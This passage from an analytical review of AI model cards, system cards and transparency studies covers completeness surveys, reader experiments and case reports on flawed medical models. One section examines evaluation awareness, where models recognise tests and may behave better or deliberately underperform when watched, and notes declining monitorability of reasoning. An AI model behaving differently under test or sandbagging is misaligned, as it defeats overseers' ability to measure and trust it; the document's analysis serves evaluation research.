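Liang and colleagues also wrote new cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and downloads of those models then rose moderately compared with 92 similar models. One of the team, a Hugging Face employee, spent about 40 minutes on each card. If someone who presumably had not built the models could write a detailed card that quickly, most of its content can't depend on a close study of the model.

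*Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) covers the model cards of 500 sentiment models, which label a text as positive, negative or neutral. Four annotators checked the cards for 39 elements of the Hugging Face template. They found nothing about evaluation in 74% of the cards, nothing about bias, risks and limitations in 96%, and nothing about unsuitable uses in 99%. For 23% of the models, they couldn't tell which output meant positive, negative or neutral, because the model returned labels such as "Label0" and the card didn't explain them.

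Model cards in newer surveys are more complete. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, sorted the contents of 100 Hugging Face cards into 11 categories and marked each category as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. Over 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and required computing power. About 65% covered safety evaluation, though often superficially. The researchers also counted 947 different section titles, including 97 for usage information, so readers may struggle to find information even when the developer has supplied it.

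| Study | Sample | Method | Evaluation present | Limits or unsuitable uses present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhat and colleagues | 132 mixed documents | One reader, yes/no questions | Under 50% | 32% (unsuitable uses) |
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 cards | Keyword search | 15% | 17% (limitations) |
| Kadasi and colleagues | 500 sentiment models | Four readers, majority vote | 26% | 1% (unsuitable uses) |
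| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 varied cards | Three levels of detail | Over 90% | About 60% (unsuitable uses) |

These figures differ too much for any one of them to be taken as the general completion rate. Much of the spread probably comes from differences in the samples. Kadasi and colleagues began with 1,207 sentiment models, of which the first 100 accounted for more than 99.99% of downloads, so most of the 500 cards they read belong to models that hardly anyone uses, and a blank card for such a model does little harm. Mamirov and colleagues describe their 100 cards only as diverse, so it is hard to know what the high figures represent.

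*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how complete the cards are for models that people use. It covers the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 (99.6%) had a card, and 376 (75.2%) had fields specific to safety.

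The second figure needs careful interpretation because Chae and colleagues identified safety content by searching for keywords from a list of risks by NIST, the American standards agency. These keywords appear both in careful test reports and in bare warnings that a model "may generate harmful content". Chae and colleagues note that developers often give such warnings without describing a test procedure or any failures they observed. The number of keywords also depended mainly on who made the model, so the 500 cards reflect the habits of a much smaller number of developers. Meta and Google used many keywords, while Alibaba's Qwen team, whose models made up about a fifth of the sample, used few.

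Developers often train a model partly on another model's outputs, but Chae and colleagues found that they rarely disclose this in any standard way. Someone who notices that a model refuses certain requests therefore can't tell whether its developers chose that behaviour or the model learned it from another company's data.

The two largest hand and keyword studies of popular models disagree about whether popularity is associated with better documentation. Kadasi and colleagues found a rank correlation of about 0.6 between downloads and completeness, while Chae and colleagues found practically no relationship between downloads and safety keywords. Both can be right, since they measured different things and sampled different models. The first sample ranges from widely used to little-used models, while the second contains only models with many downloads.

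### Reported scores and re-measured scores

Kadasi and colleagues also checked whether the scores in the cards' evaluation sections were accurate. About 60% of the 500 sentiment models had no reported score. The researchers tested the others that had usable scores on three standard datasets of tweets, Amazon reviews and sentences about finance. About 88% did worse than their cards reported, and the researchers conclude that 88% of the models' authors "overstate" performance.

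The experiment doesn't show that, because Kadasi and colleagues used stand-ins from similar fields for the test data, which almost none of the model authors had named. An author might have honestly reported 0.85 on their own data for a model that scored 0.60 on the stand-in. Some stand-ins were also poor matches. The paper's example of a popular model that generalises badly is a German sentiment model, which the paper ranked by its performance on English tweets.

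A further test used 1,000 Reddit comments from forums about ten Asian countries, mostly on politics. The models' average F1, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both false alarms and missed cases, was 0.41, compared with the average of 0.74 reported on their cards. The people who labelled the comments agreed with each other only moderately (0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect), so some of the models' apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels.

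The comparison establishes that readers of these cards can't tell an inflated score from a true score obtained under other conditions. One line naming the test data would usually be enough to distinguish them, and writing it doesn't require looking inside the model. However, models with more complete cards did not perform much better. The correlation between completeness and performance was between 0.15 and 0.23 on the easier test examples.

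### Checklists with no question about how the model works

Bhat and colleagues based their 22 questions on the original form, so the questions also leave out how a model works. The most relevant ones cover only the model's type and training process. Hugging Face's longer template has an optional "Model Examination" element that would suit evidence about how a model works, but when Kadasi and colleagues discuss individual elements, they concentrate on the compulsory ones.

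*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) found no information on explainability in any of the ten model cards it examined, a very small sample. The study checked the cards against 43 requirements drawn from ethics guidelines, documentation frameworks and earlier studies. It took five at random from 22 cards that earlier researchers had praised, including those for OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper and the language model Falcon-180B. The other five came at random from the 30 models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025.

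Ten cards are too few for a precise estimate. Even if they were a simple random sample of all cards, a result of zero in ten would be compatible with a true share as high as about 26%. The result therefore doesn't conflict with Mamirov and colleagues, who found something on interpretability in roughly 20% of their 100 cards. But half of the ten cards were chosen because researchers admired them, so the sample should, if anything, have made developers' documentation look better than it is.

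Under explainability, Puhlfürß and colleagues looked for how and for whom the model generates explanations, and how the developer tested their quality. Both criteria concern explanations provided to a system's users, such as the reasons a lender's software gives for refusing a loan. A developer could therefore describe a network's internal steps in full and meet neither criterion. A card could also meet the first by describing how a chatbot generates reasons for its answers, even if those reasons don't match what the model computes. The study puts details of architecture and algorithms under a different heading, and seven of the ten cards included them. The cards thus described, to some extent, how the developers had built their models, but offered no way to get an explanation of an output.

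Of the 26 guidelines that Puhlfürß and colleagues read, 21 call for documentation of how a model generates explanations and for whom. So do two of the three documentation frameworks, IBM's factsheets and a University of Bristol format designed specifically for explainability. The third, the original model card framework, does not, so a developer can follow it fully without covering the subject.

Mamirov and colleagues included interpretability among their 11 categories without defining it, and over 80% of their cards had nothing on it. They then designed a scoring scheme, in which three language models vote on how completely a developer has covered each item, and applied it to the public documentation of 50 models. Safety evaluation earns up to 25% of the marks, severe risks such as cyberattacks earn 20%, and the architecture earns 4%. Interpretability earns none, so a developer could get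 full marks without explaining how the model turns an input into an output.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the best-known measure of openness among AI companies, has the same gap. It scored 13 companies on 100 one-point indicators. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers gathered the information for the other six. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

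None of the 100 indicators covers findings about how a model's internal parts produce its outputs, though companies can earn points for disclosing an organisation chart or the amount of water used in training. The closest indicators cover the architecture, the training objectives and whether the company has released the weights. Releasing the weights lets outsiders study the model for themselves, but a company can earn credit for it without explaining how the model works.

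The index requires more disclosure about how a model was made. It has indicators for where the training data came from, the purpose of each data processing step, why the company generated artificial data, and what instructions it gave to the people who wrote new examples. A company with a perfect score would have told the public a good deal about why its model came out as it did, but few companies are close to one. Wan and colleagues found that companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, and how people use the models after release.

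The index also found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. If the training data included the questions, the model's score doesn't reliably measure how well it answers new ones, and readers have no way to correct for this.

The average had been 58 in 2024. Part of the fall comes from new indicators and new companies, so it isn't an exact measure of a change in behaviour. But most of the companies scored in both editions lost points, with Meta losing 29 and OpenAI 14.

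A company's transparency score depends heavily on the checklist used. In December 2025, xAI tied for last in the index with 14 out of 100, while Mamirov and colleagues scored it at about 80%, among the highest. Their scheme gives most weight to safety tests, which xAI publishes, and little or none to the labour, energy and usage figures that make up much of the index. Differences between automated and human scoring may also have contributed. Neither score measures whether the company can explain its models.

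### What frontier system cards contain

Developers of the most capable models publish much more than a model card requires. Mamirov and colleagues compared the documents for five leading models of 2025 and found that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety testing. Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4.5 included interpretability studies, which examine a model's internal activity. The system cards of 2026 continue this trend and address all five reader questions, though to very different degrees.

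Model cards and system cards give most of their space to purpose and performance. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, introduces the model as an upgrade with gains in coding, computer use and long office tasks, then reports test results by area. Some of its assurance relies on comparison with an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk (the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend). Anthropic found Opus 5 no more capable overall and saw no new alignment properties of concern. To judge how strong that assurance is, a reader needs to check the evidence on Fable 5.

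In its later card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports its strongest cyber results so far. It also mentions being more uncertain after disclosures about how models behaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, dated 3 September 2026, opens by reporting that Astra is the first of the company's models to reach its "Critical" level in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. A network administrator can prepare for this capability without knowing how the model achieves it.

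OpenAI's (2026) system card for Astra includes a log of changes. On 22 September, the company corrected the model's results on HealthBench, a set of health-related tests, because it had misconfigured the original evaluation. Readers had therefore been given wrong health scores for the first 19 days. The same day, the company added information about two further models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and, in an appendix, Astra's results on updated versions of some of its alignment tests. A week later, it added an appendix on dots, a product consisting of always-on agents that run on Astra. Keeping such a log is good practice, and many model cards lack one.

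**Why the model gave a particular output.** The cards offer only a few partial causal explanations. In the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, Anthropic reports that the model had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm and had room for improvement in some areas of child safety. The company largely dealt with this by changing claude.ai's system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions the website gives the model before a user types anything. Since Anthropic changed the instructions and saw the behaviour improve, this comes close to an intervention in Woodward's sense. The explanation is also useful to businesses that run the same model with their own instructions, because they may not get the improvement.

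The other main source is the intermediate reasoning that current models usually write out before they answer, which evaluators read for signs of bad intentions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, by the industry analyst Patience (2026), reports that OpenAI's card documents a real decline in how easily evaluators can monitor Astra's reasoning. Reasoning text was also never a complete record. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that this kind of monitoring misses any reasoning that doesn't appear in the text.

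The cards sometimes describe the steps by which the product as a whole produces an answer. Anthropic states in the Fable 5 card that one of its safeguards, which concerns the development of frontier language models, triggers a fallback to an Opus model. Some answers that a user gets from Fable 5 may therefore come from a different model, which the user could not have discovered by testing with ordinary questions.

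The evidence about what happens inside the network is much narrower. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of part of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a measurement from white-box access, in which researchers inspect a model's internal activity as well as its outputs. In about 29% of the transcripts from behavioural audits, that activity indicated that the model was treating the situation as a possible test, whether or not its text mentioned this. A figure like this is a finding about mechanism, but it concerns one internal state and doesn't describe the steps between a request and a reply.

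**Why the developers built it this way.** OpenAI and Anthropic give reasons for particular safeguards. OpenAI's overview links its stronger protections against harmful cyber actions to the Critical rating, and Anthropic says it is working to fix the self-harm and child-safety problems in training instead of relying on the system prompt. Both companies have a weaker record of explaining their larger choices about data. In the 2025 transparency index, both were in a middle group that averaged 36 out of 100.

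An outsider can check only some of this. Anyone with paid access can send the models questions, and could rerun a test if the developer published the test questions and scoring method, but Wan and colleagues found that companies often gave too little detail for that. Checking a claim about internal activity requires the weights, which neither company releases for these models, so the reader has to trust the developer or someone the developer has given inside access. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes one such arrangement, in which Anthropic showed existing internal documents to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and answered METR's questions about a report on sabotage risk.

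The LessWrong critique of the Opus 4.8 card points out that the automated evaluators come largely from the same family of models as the one under test. Their agreement may therefore reflect shared assumptions. The hundred copies of BERT, for example, nearly all failed on passive sentences, so checking one copy's answers against another's would rarely have exposed the mistakes. The critique calls the card "particularly thorough and honest about its own limits" and doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe, but it argues that Anthropic draws some conclusions with more confidence than its methods justify.

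### When a model can tell that it is being tested

If a language model can recognise a test and behaves differently when it does, its test results are a poor guide to how it behaves elsewhere. Developers call this recognition evaluation awareness. It is "verbalized" if the model mentions it in its text.

A little algebra shows when this matters. Suppose that a model misbehaves at a rate $m_1$ when it takes the situation for a test and $m_0$ when it doesn't, and that nothing else about the situation affects the rate. Let *q* be the share of tests that it recognises and *r* the share of ordinary conversations that it mistakes for tests. Then

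$$\text{rate in use} - \text{rate in tests} = (q - r)(m_0 - m_1)$$

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it sees no sign of a test, never misbehaves when it sees one, and never mistakes ordinary use for a test. If it recognises 29% of tests, the developer will measure a rate of 0.71%, which is too low but not badly misleading. If it recognises 95% of them, the developer will measure 0.05%, a twentieth of the true rate in use. Running a hundred times as many tests would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this bias.

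This resembles the problem with the two smile detectors, where the test portraits differed from video calls in a way that happened to affect one detector's output. Test situations can differ from real ones by containing cues that they are artificial, such as an implausibly convenient opportunity to steal a password. More capable models are likely to pick up more of these cues.

The formula also shows why awareness alone doesn't discredit a result. The gap disappears if the model behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested, so that $m_0$ equals $m_1$, or if it takes ordinary conversations for tests as often as it recognises real ones. High scores for ability are fairly safe from the problem, because a model can't solve a hard mathematics problem merely by recognising that it is in a test. Low scores for dangerous abilities are more vulnerable, because a model could in principle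 do worse than it is able to.

In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports improvement over Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures, but also significantly higher verbalized evaluation awareness than in earlier models. Sonnet 5 may behave better, recognise more of the tests, or both, so outside readers can't tell from these two findings how much of the improvement will carry over into ordinary use.

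Internal measurements on Mythos Preview suggest that counting verbal mentions gives only a lower limit on how often a model recognises a test, and the LessWrong critique argues that Anthropic also underestimates awareness in Opus 4.8. Comparing runs with and without recognition doesn't isolate its effect, because the most artificial scenarios are often also the most extreme. To isolate it, a developer has to change the recognition while keeping the scenario fixed, either by removing the telltale cues from the prompt or by altering the internal activity that represents them. Outsiders with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs, so they can try only the first method.

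## Experiments with readers of documentation

A developer can complete every section of a model card and still leave readers with the wrong idea of the model. In their survey of the field, *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023) point out that requiring disclosure doesn't ensure that the information is useful or readers can understand it. Testing whether it is takes experiments with readers, and the results depend heavily on what the researchers measure.

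Someone who has just read the smile detector's card may feel informed, which means only that she found the card clear and helpful. She may trust the detector appropriately, accepting its labels when they are right and overruling them when they are wrong. She may be able to predict which label it will give a new photograph. Or she may know the detector's mechanism. Having one of these doesn't guarantee the others. Someone who has used the detector for a year may predict its mistakes very well without knowing anything about its filters.

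### Analysts who couldn't say what a model was for

For *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues interviewed 30 people about documentation for a model that labels sentences as positive or negative. Ten were experts in fields such as machine learning and AI ethics. All ten doubted that an analyst without specialist training would understand a standard model card or know how to act on it.

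The researchers then recruited 20 such analysts, who used models at work but had no degree-level training in machine learning, statistics or computer science. In an hour-long session, each analyst explored the model's real card on Hugging Face while thinking aloud, then saw a demonstration of an interactive card and tried it out. The interactive card let analysts type in a sentence to see how the model labelled it, compare performance across groups of sentences, or upload their own data.

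Almost half of the analysts couldn't correctly explain what the model did from the standard card alone. Four thought it was a general text classifier and couldn't anticipate that it would output "positive" or "negative". Another thought the training dataset was the model. Three more gave the right answer but weren't confident in it. Readers were confused partly because they had to combine two cards, one for a general language model called DistilBERT and one for the version that developers had fine-tuned to detect sentiment. This is a poor result even for a small sample, because a model's purpose should be the easiest of the five questions for a card to answer.

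Eighteen of the 20 analysts found the interactive card easier to read and understand, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work. These answers measure how informed the analysts felt. They all saw the standard card first, so they already knew something about the model when they reached the interactive one. Crisan and colleagues didn't ask them to predict the label for a new sentence. The interactive card might well have helped with that, since an analyst can test the model on a small scale by typing in sentences.

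Analysts liked the plainer language, the short summary and the warnings about groups with too few examples, none of which depended on interaction. Some of the wording was still unclear. One analyst read "bias" as a technical term for fitting the training data too closely, rather than as a reference to discrimination. Another asked how anyone would know which uses were "unintended".

### A stated accuracy before and after experience

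The accuracy figure is probably the part of a card that most readers remember. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) tested the figure's effect on 1,994 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for short tasks. For each of 40 real speed dates, participants read about the date and predicted whether one of the daters would want to see the other again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer.

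Some participants read that the model had predicted correctly for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of daters in an earlier test, while others received no figure. Everyone saw the same 40 dates and the same predictions. The figures were true, because the researchers had built four models that had those held-out accuracies and agreed on all 40 dates. This is the reverse of underspecification, because the models' scores differed widely but the predictions participants saw were identical.

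Participants who read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than those who read 60%, 70% or no figure. After 20 dates, a screen showed them how accurate they and the model had been. For every participant, the model had got 16 of the 20 right, or 80%. After that, the stated figure still affected how often people switched to the model's answer, but it accounted for only 1.4% of the variation, down from about 6%. A bonus of ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

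Readers can reasonably keep some faith in the original accuracy figure. A model that is truly 90% accurate will get 16 or fewer right in about 13% of batches of 20, so one such batch is weak evidence against a result from 500 held-out cases. The evidence would be stronger if the new cases differed from the test data.

Yin and colleagues then varied how well the model performed in front of people. In an experiment with 757 participants, stating an accuracy of 90% rather than 60% had no detectable effect once people learned that the model had scored only 55%, but it still had an effect when the model had scored 100%. In a third experiment, with 1,042 participants and a wider gap between the stated accuracies (50% and 90%), the stated accuracy still had an effect after people had seen a score of 55%. Participants also followed the model more in the second half if it had done better in the first,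 whatever its stated accuracy.

These experiments measure how much people trust a model, but not whether they accept its correct predictions and reject its wrong ones. Someone who rejects a fifth of the predictions at random will agree with the model as often as someone who rejects exactly the fifth that are wrong. Many users also don't get the feedback that participants saw on screen. A bank employee may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have. Meanwhile, the employee may have little besides the figure in the documentation to judge the model by.

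### More facts, and more faith in wrong answers

Model cards contain more than an accuracy figure. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) tested a wider range of information about a model on 175 adults. The participants told apart similar animals, such as leopards and jaguars, and judged which of two photographs showed the larger crowd. For some questions they received a real model's recommendation, and for others they could also watch short videos about the model's training data, its architecture, its accuracy on that type of question and the numbers behind that recommendation. In one version of the task they had to watch all four.

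The extra information led people to follow the model more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. They followed wrong recommendations even on questions that people mostly answered correctly without the model. Some of the videos contained good reasons to doubt the model, such as very low and nearly equal probabilities for the two animals, but people still followed it. Participants who knew a lot about machine learning made the same mistake.

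The researchers chose questions so that half of the recommendations were wrong. The models' real accuracy on these types of question was between 72% and 93%, so the same increase in trust would do less harm in ordinary use and might help. But it would not help people recognise wrong recommendations, which is a large part of what a card's performance figures are for.

### Warnings about where a model fails

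A more direct approach is to warn people when a model is likely to be wrong. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested this with 225 people on three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. For each task, one group worked alone, another saw an AI's answers, and a third saw the same kind of answers with short warnings. A warning might be that the model was 20% accurate for this type of review. These warnings are in effect disaggregated performance figures, shown alongside the cases they apply to.

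The AI was a mock-up, so the researchers could choose its mistakes in advance. Each participant labelled 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, 2 of 5 in one difficult group and 1 of 5 in another. For reviews, the difficult groups were those with fewer than 50 words and those with more than three exclamation marks.

People with the AI's answers and the warnings did better than people working alone on reviews (95% confidence interval: 6 to 22 percentage points) and on birds (0 to 16 points). They did not differ significantly on satellite images, where people working alone already scored about 90%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the warnings, because the people with warnings also had the AI's answers. Compared with people who saw the AI's answers without warnings, they did not differ significantly overall in any of the three tasks. With about 25 people in each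 group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

A warning helped most clearly with two similar species of woodpecker. People who saw the AI's answers without a warning did worse on these birds than people who worked alone, because they accepted its mistakes. People who also saw a warning did no worse than those who worked alone.

A warning may fail even when the reader understands it. In the review task, each review was either genuine or fake, so where the model was right only 20% of the time, the opposite answer was right 80% of the time. Reversing the AI's answer on every flagged review and accepting it on all the others would have scored 26 out of 30. Accepting every answer would have scored 22, and the participants with warnings averaged less than that. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people didn't know whether to overrule an answer they knew was probably wrong.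 A card that gives an error rate but no advice on how to act on it may leave its readers in the same position.

The warnings didn't significantly change how much people said they trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or whether they wanted to use it again. A survey alone would have missed the effect seen with the woodpeckers.

### Reasons for individual answers

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested whether explanations improve people's judgement, which performance figures often fail to do. They recruited 1,626 people and used beer reviews, book reviews and questions from the American law school admission test, the LSAT. They chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, such as 63%. Others also saw an explanation. For reviews, this was a set of highlighted words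 or a highlighted sentence, and for the LSAT it was a short argument for the answer.

The AI's answers and confidence were useful to people even without an explanation. On beer reviews, people working alone scored 82%, the AI scored 84%, and people who saw its answers and confidence scored 89%. People who also saw an explanation of the AI's answer scored 88%, which was not significantly different. None of the explanations significantly improved on showing just the answer and confidence in any of the tasks.

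The overall scores conceal two opposing effects. Let *p* be the AI's accuracy, *a* the share of its right answers that people accept and *b* the share of its wrong answers that they accept. If there are only two possible answers, then

$$\text{joint accuracy} = p\,a + (1-p)(1-b)$$

On beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer tended to help people when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. For example, the AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews. If an explanation persuades someone to accept one more of its right answers and one more of its eight wrong ones, their score doesn't change. On book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that its mistakes there were obvious enough for people to learn to rely on it less.

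The formula also helps explain why earlier researchers reported better results. If an explanation raises *a* and *b* by the same amount *x*, joint accuracy rises by (2*p* − 1)*x*, so even an indiscriminate increase in trust raises the score when the AI is right more than half the time. In one earlier experiment on fake hotel reviews, people scored 51% alone and 75% with an AI's help. They would have scored 87%, the AI's own accuracy, by accepting all its answers.

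Some participants saw explanations that one of the researchers had written or selected by hand. When the AI's confidence was low, these also made the case for its second choice. People liked them, as the share who rated the AI's help as useful shows:

| Task | Confidence only | Confidence and handmade explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 57% | 70% |
| Book reviews | 49% | 65% |
| LSAT questions | 45% | 63% |

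People therefore felt better informed without becoming more accurate. However, Bansal and colleagues tested whether plausible reasons improve decisions and couldn't test whether faithful ones do, so their experiment provides little evidence about the value of knowing a model's mechanism. For the LSAT, the researcher wrote a supporting argument for every possible answer, including the wrong ones, and none of these arguments described what the model computed. The automatic highlights came from LIME, a method that estimates which words influenced an answer by fitting a simpler model to similar inputs.

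### Showing people the whole mechanism

Complete and faithful explanations are possible if the model is simple enough. For *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. The model added up a fixed amount for each feature, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. One version used two features and the other used eight. Some people saw all the amounts, while others saw only the prediction. The two versions gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all the apartments, so any difference in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

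In the first two experiments, the researchers measured whether people could predict a model's outputs. Participants studied ten apartments, then guessed what the model would predict for new ones. Those who saw the workings of the two-feature model made the best guesses. Those who saw the workings of the eight-feature model made the worst, less accurate even than people who saw none of that model's workings, although they had all the information they needed to calculate the answer exactly. A full description of a mechanism therefore doesn't guarantee that people can use it, at least when they do the sums in their heads and are paid a flat $2.50 regardless of accuracy.

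The experiments also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model valued the two extra bathrooms at $700,000, which made its prediction far too high. People who saw these amounts could have spotted the problem, but they stayed closer to the bad prediction than people who didn't see them. Everyone with a model overestimated the price compared with people who had no model.

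Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they learned about the model, and those who later saw its workings were no worse at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms to some people. When people didn't get this message, those who saw the workings were again worse at correcting the model's mistakes, but there was no significant difference when they did. The harm was avoidable, but seeing the workings didn't make people significantly better at catching mistakes in any of the four experiments.

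Knowing the mechanism helped the researchers themselves, who noticed from the amounts that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms and so found the three-bathroom problem. They say this would have been harder with a model whose workings they couldn't see. They had time to look for weaknesses, whereas the participants had to price one apartment after another. Information about a mechanism may therefore be more useful for designing a stress test than for making a quick decision. The simple message from the researchers' analysis helped participants more than the full list of amounts did.

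### Predicting outputs from a model card

Of these researchers, only Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to predict a model's outputs before seeing them, and their participants learned from examples and coefficients, not from a model card. None of the experiments tested readers of a system card or users of a modern chatbot. Most participants were online workers doing unfamiliar tasks for a few dollars, so doctors or engineers who use one system every day might respond differently.

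The same method could work for a model card. Researchers could give one group the smile detector's card, give another group only its overall accuracy, and ask both to predict its labels for new photographs. If the detector is right 90% of the time, though, a person who has read nothing can predict its label 90% of the time by deciding whether the face is smiling. Only photographs that the detector gets wrong would show whether readers had learned anything about the detector itself from the card. The test would also need some that it gets right, so that readers couldn't succeed by always expecting a mistake.

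Researchers could ask readers of a chatbot's system card to predict whether the model will refuse a particular request or solve a particular problem. Chatbots can give different answers to the same request, so readers would have to estimate how often each result occurs, and researchers would have to run each request many times to score those estimates.

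## Case reports: what documentation said and what investigation found

Readers can learn from a document only what its writer knew and chose to include. Each of the five models below tested well but had a serious fault that the tests didn't reveal. Investigators later traced each fault to a likely cause, so we can ask whether a fuller document would have exposed it. Three of the models were in wide use. The other two, a pneumonia model from the 1990s and a chest X-ray network from 2018, were research projects, but researchers examined them unusually closely.

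### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers from several institutions compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project and reuses some of its data. On one dataset, the neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weighted score for each feature. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A model card reporting these figures would have made the network look like the better choice.

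Another method in the project produced human-readable rules, including one that said pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The rule matched the data, even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Doctors usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had sent them home because of their low risk scores, they would have lost the care that reduced their risk.

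The model estimated one quantity, and the hospital needed another:

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma}) \quad \text{and} \quad P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma},\ do(\text{send home}))$$

The left side is the death rate among asthmatic patients under the care they received, and the right side is the rate if the hospital sent all of them home, where *do* marks an intervention. Suppose 5% die with intensive care and 20% would die at home. A model that predicts 5% will pass a held-out test, because the held-out patients also went to intensive care. Disaggregated evaluation would be even more misleading, because a separate row for asthma would show predictions that matched the outcomes. Even a test at another hospital would confirm the 5% if doctors there treated asthma the same way.

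The project's researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They knew how to repair the asthma fault, for example by retraining without asthmatic patients, but they worried about similar faults they hadn't found. For instance, if doctors also treated pregnant women aggressively, a network might score pregnancy as protective. Logistic regression had picked up the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could correct it by changing one weight. Caruana and colleagues don't describe checking the networks directly. The researchers reasoned that if the rule-based method had found the pattern, the networks must have too.

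Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to a dataset of 14,199 of the project's patients. They trained a more accurate kind of readable model on 9,847 of them and kept the other 4,352 for testing. The model calculates a risk score by adding separate terms for the features, and for a few pairs of features:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

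Here $\beta_0$ is a baseline and each $f_j$ is a curve that a doctor can look at, such as risk against age. The model's AUC was 0.858, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and two methods that are hard to read (0.846 and 0.849), so the readable model was no less accurate on this dataset. The asthma pattern appeared again, along with lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, but they hadn't confirmed it.

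If fuller documentation had stated that the model predicted death after whatever treatment the patient received, a careful doctor might have thought of patients who get extra treatment, such as those with asthma. The doctor could then have changed "asthma" from yes to no in a few records and watched the score, without seeing inside the model. But this method checks one suspicion at a time, and nobody in the 1990s seems to have suspected chest pain. Caruana (2017) argued that a human expert must be able to understand and edit a medical model before anyone uses it, even if its AUC is 0.95. The case supports the slightly weaker conclusion that someone must find out what the model relies on. Because this model had 46 named features, a persistent tester could do much of that from outside.

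### A chest X-ray network and the hospitals it could recognise

A tester has far less idea of what to change in an X-ray, because it has no list of named features. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) reproduced an existing network for finding pneumonia on chest X-rays and tested it across three American hospital systems. They trained the network on pooled images from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.931 on test images from the same two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

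Part of the high score came from a difference between the hospitals. About 34% of Mount Sinai's images showed signs of pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. A program that ignored the lungs and simply ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would therefore do well. For a ranking with only two levels,

$$AUC = \frac{1 + a - b}{2}$$

where *a* is the share of pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai and *b* is the share of the other images that do. In the full dataset these are about 91% and 20%, which gives an AUC of 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on the test images.

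To test whether a network could recognise hospitals, the researchers trained a second one solely to do that. It identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. A heat map showed that it responded strongly to a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, though most other regions of the image were also enough to identify the hospital. Because the heat map came from the second network, it doesn't establish that the pneumonia network used the token, or even that it used any information about the hospital.

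An experiment on the training data provides better evidence. Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the division of those cases between the two systems changed.

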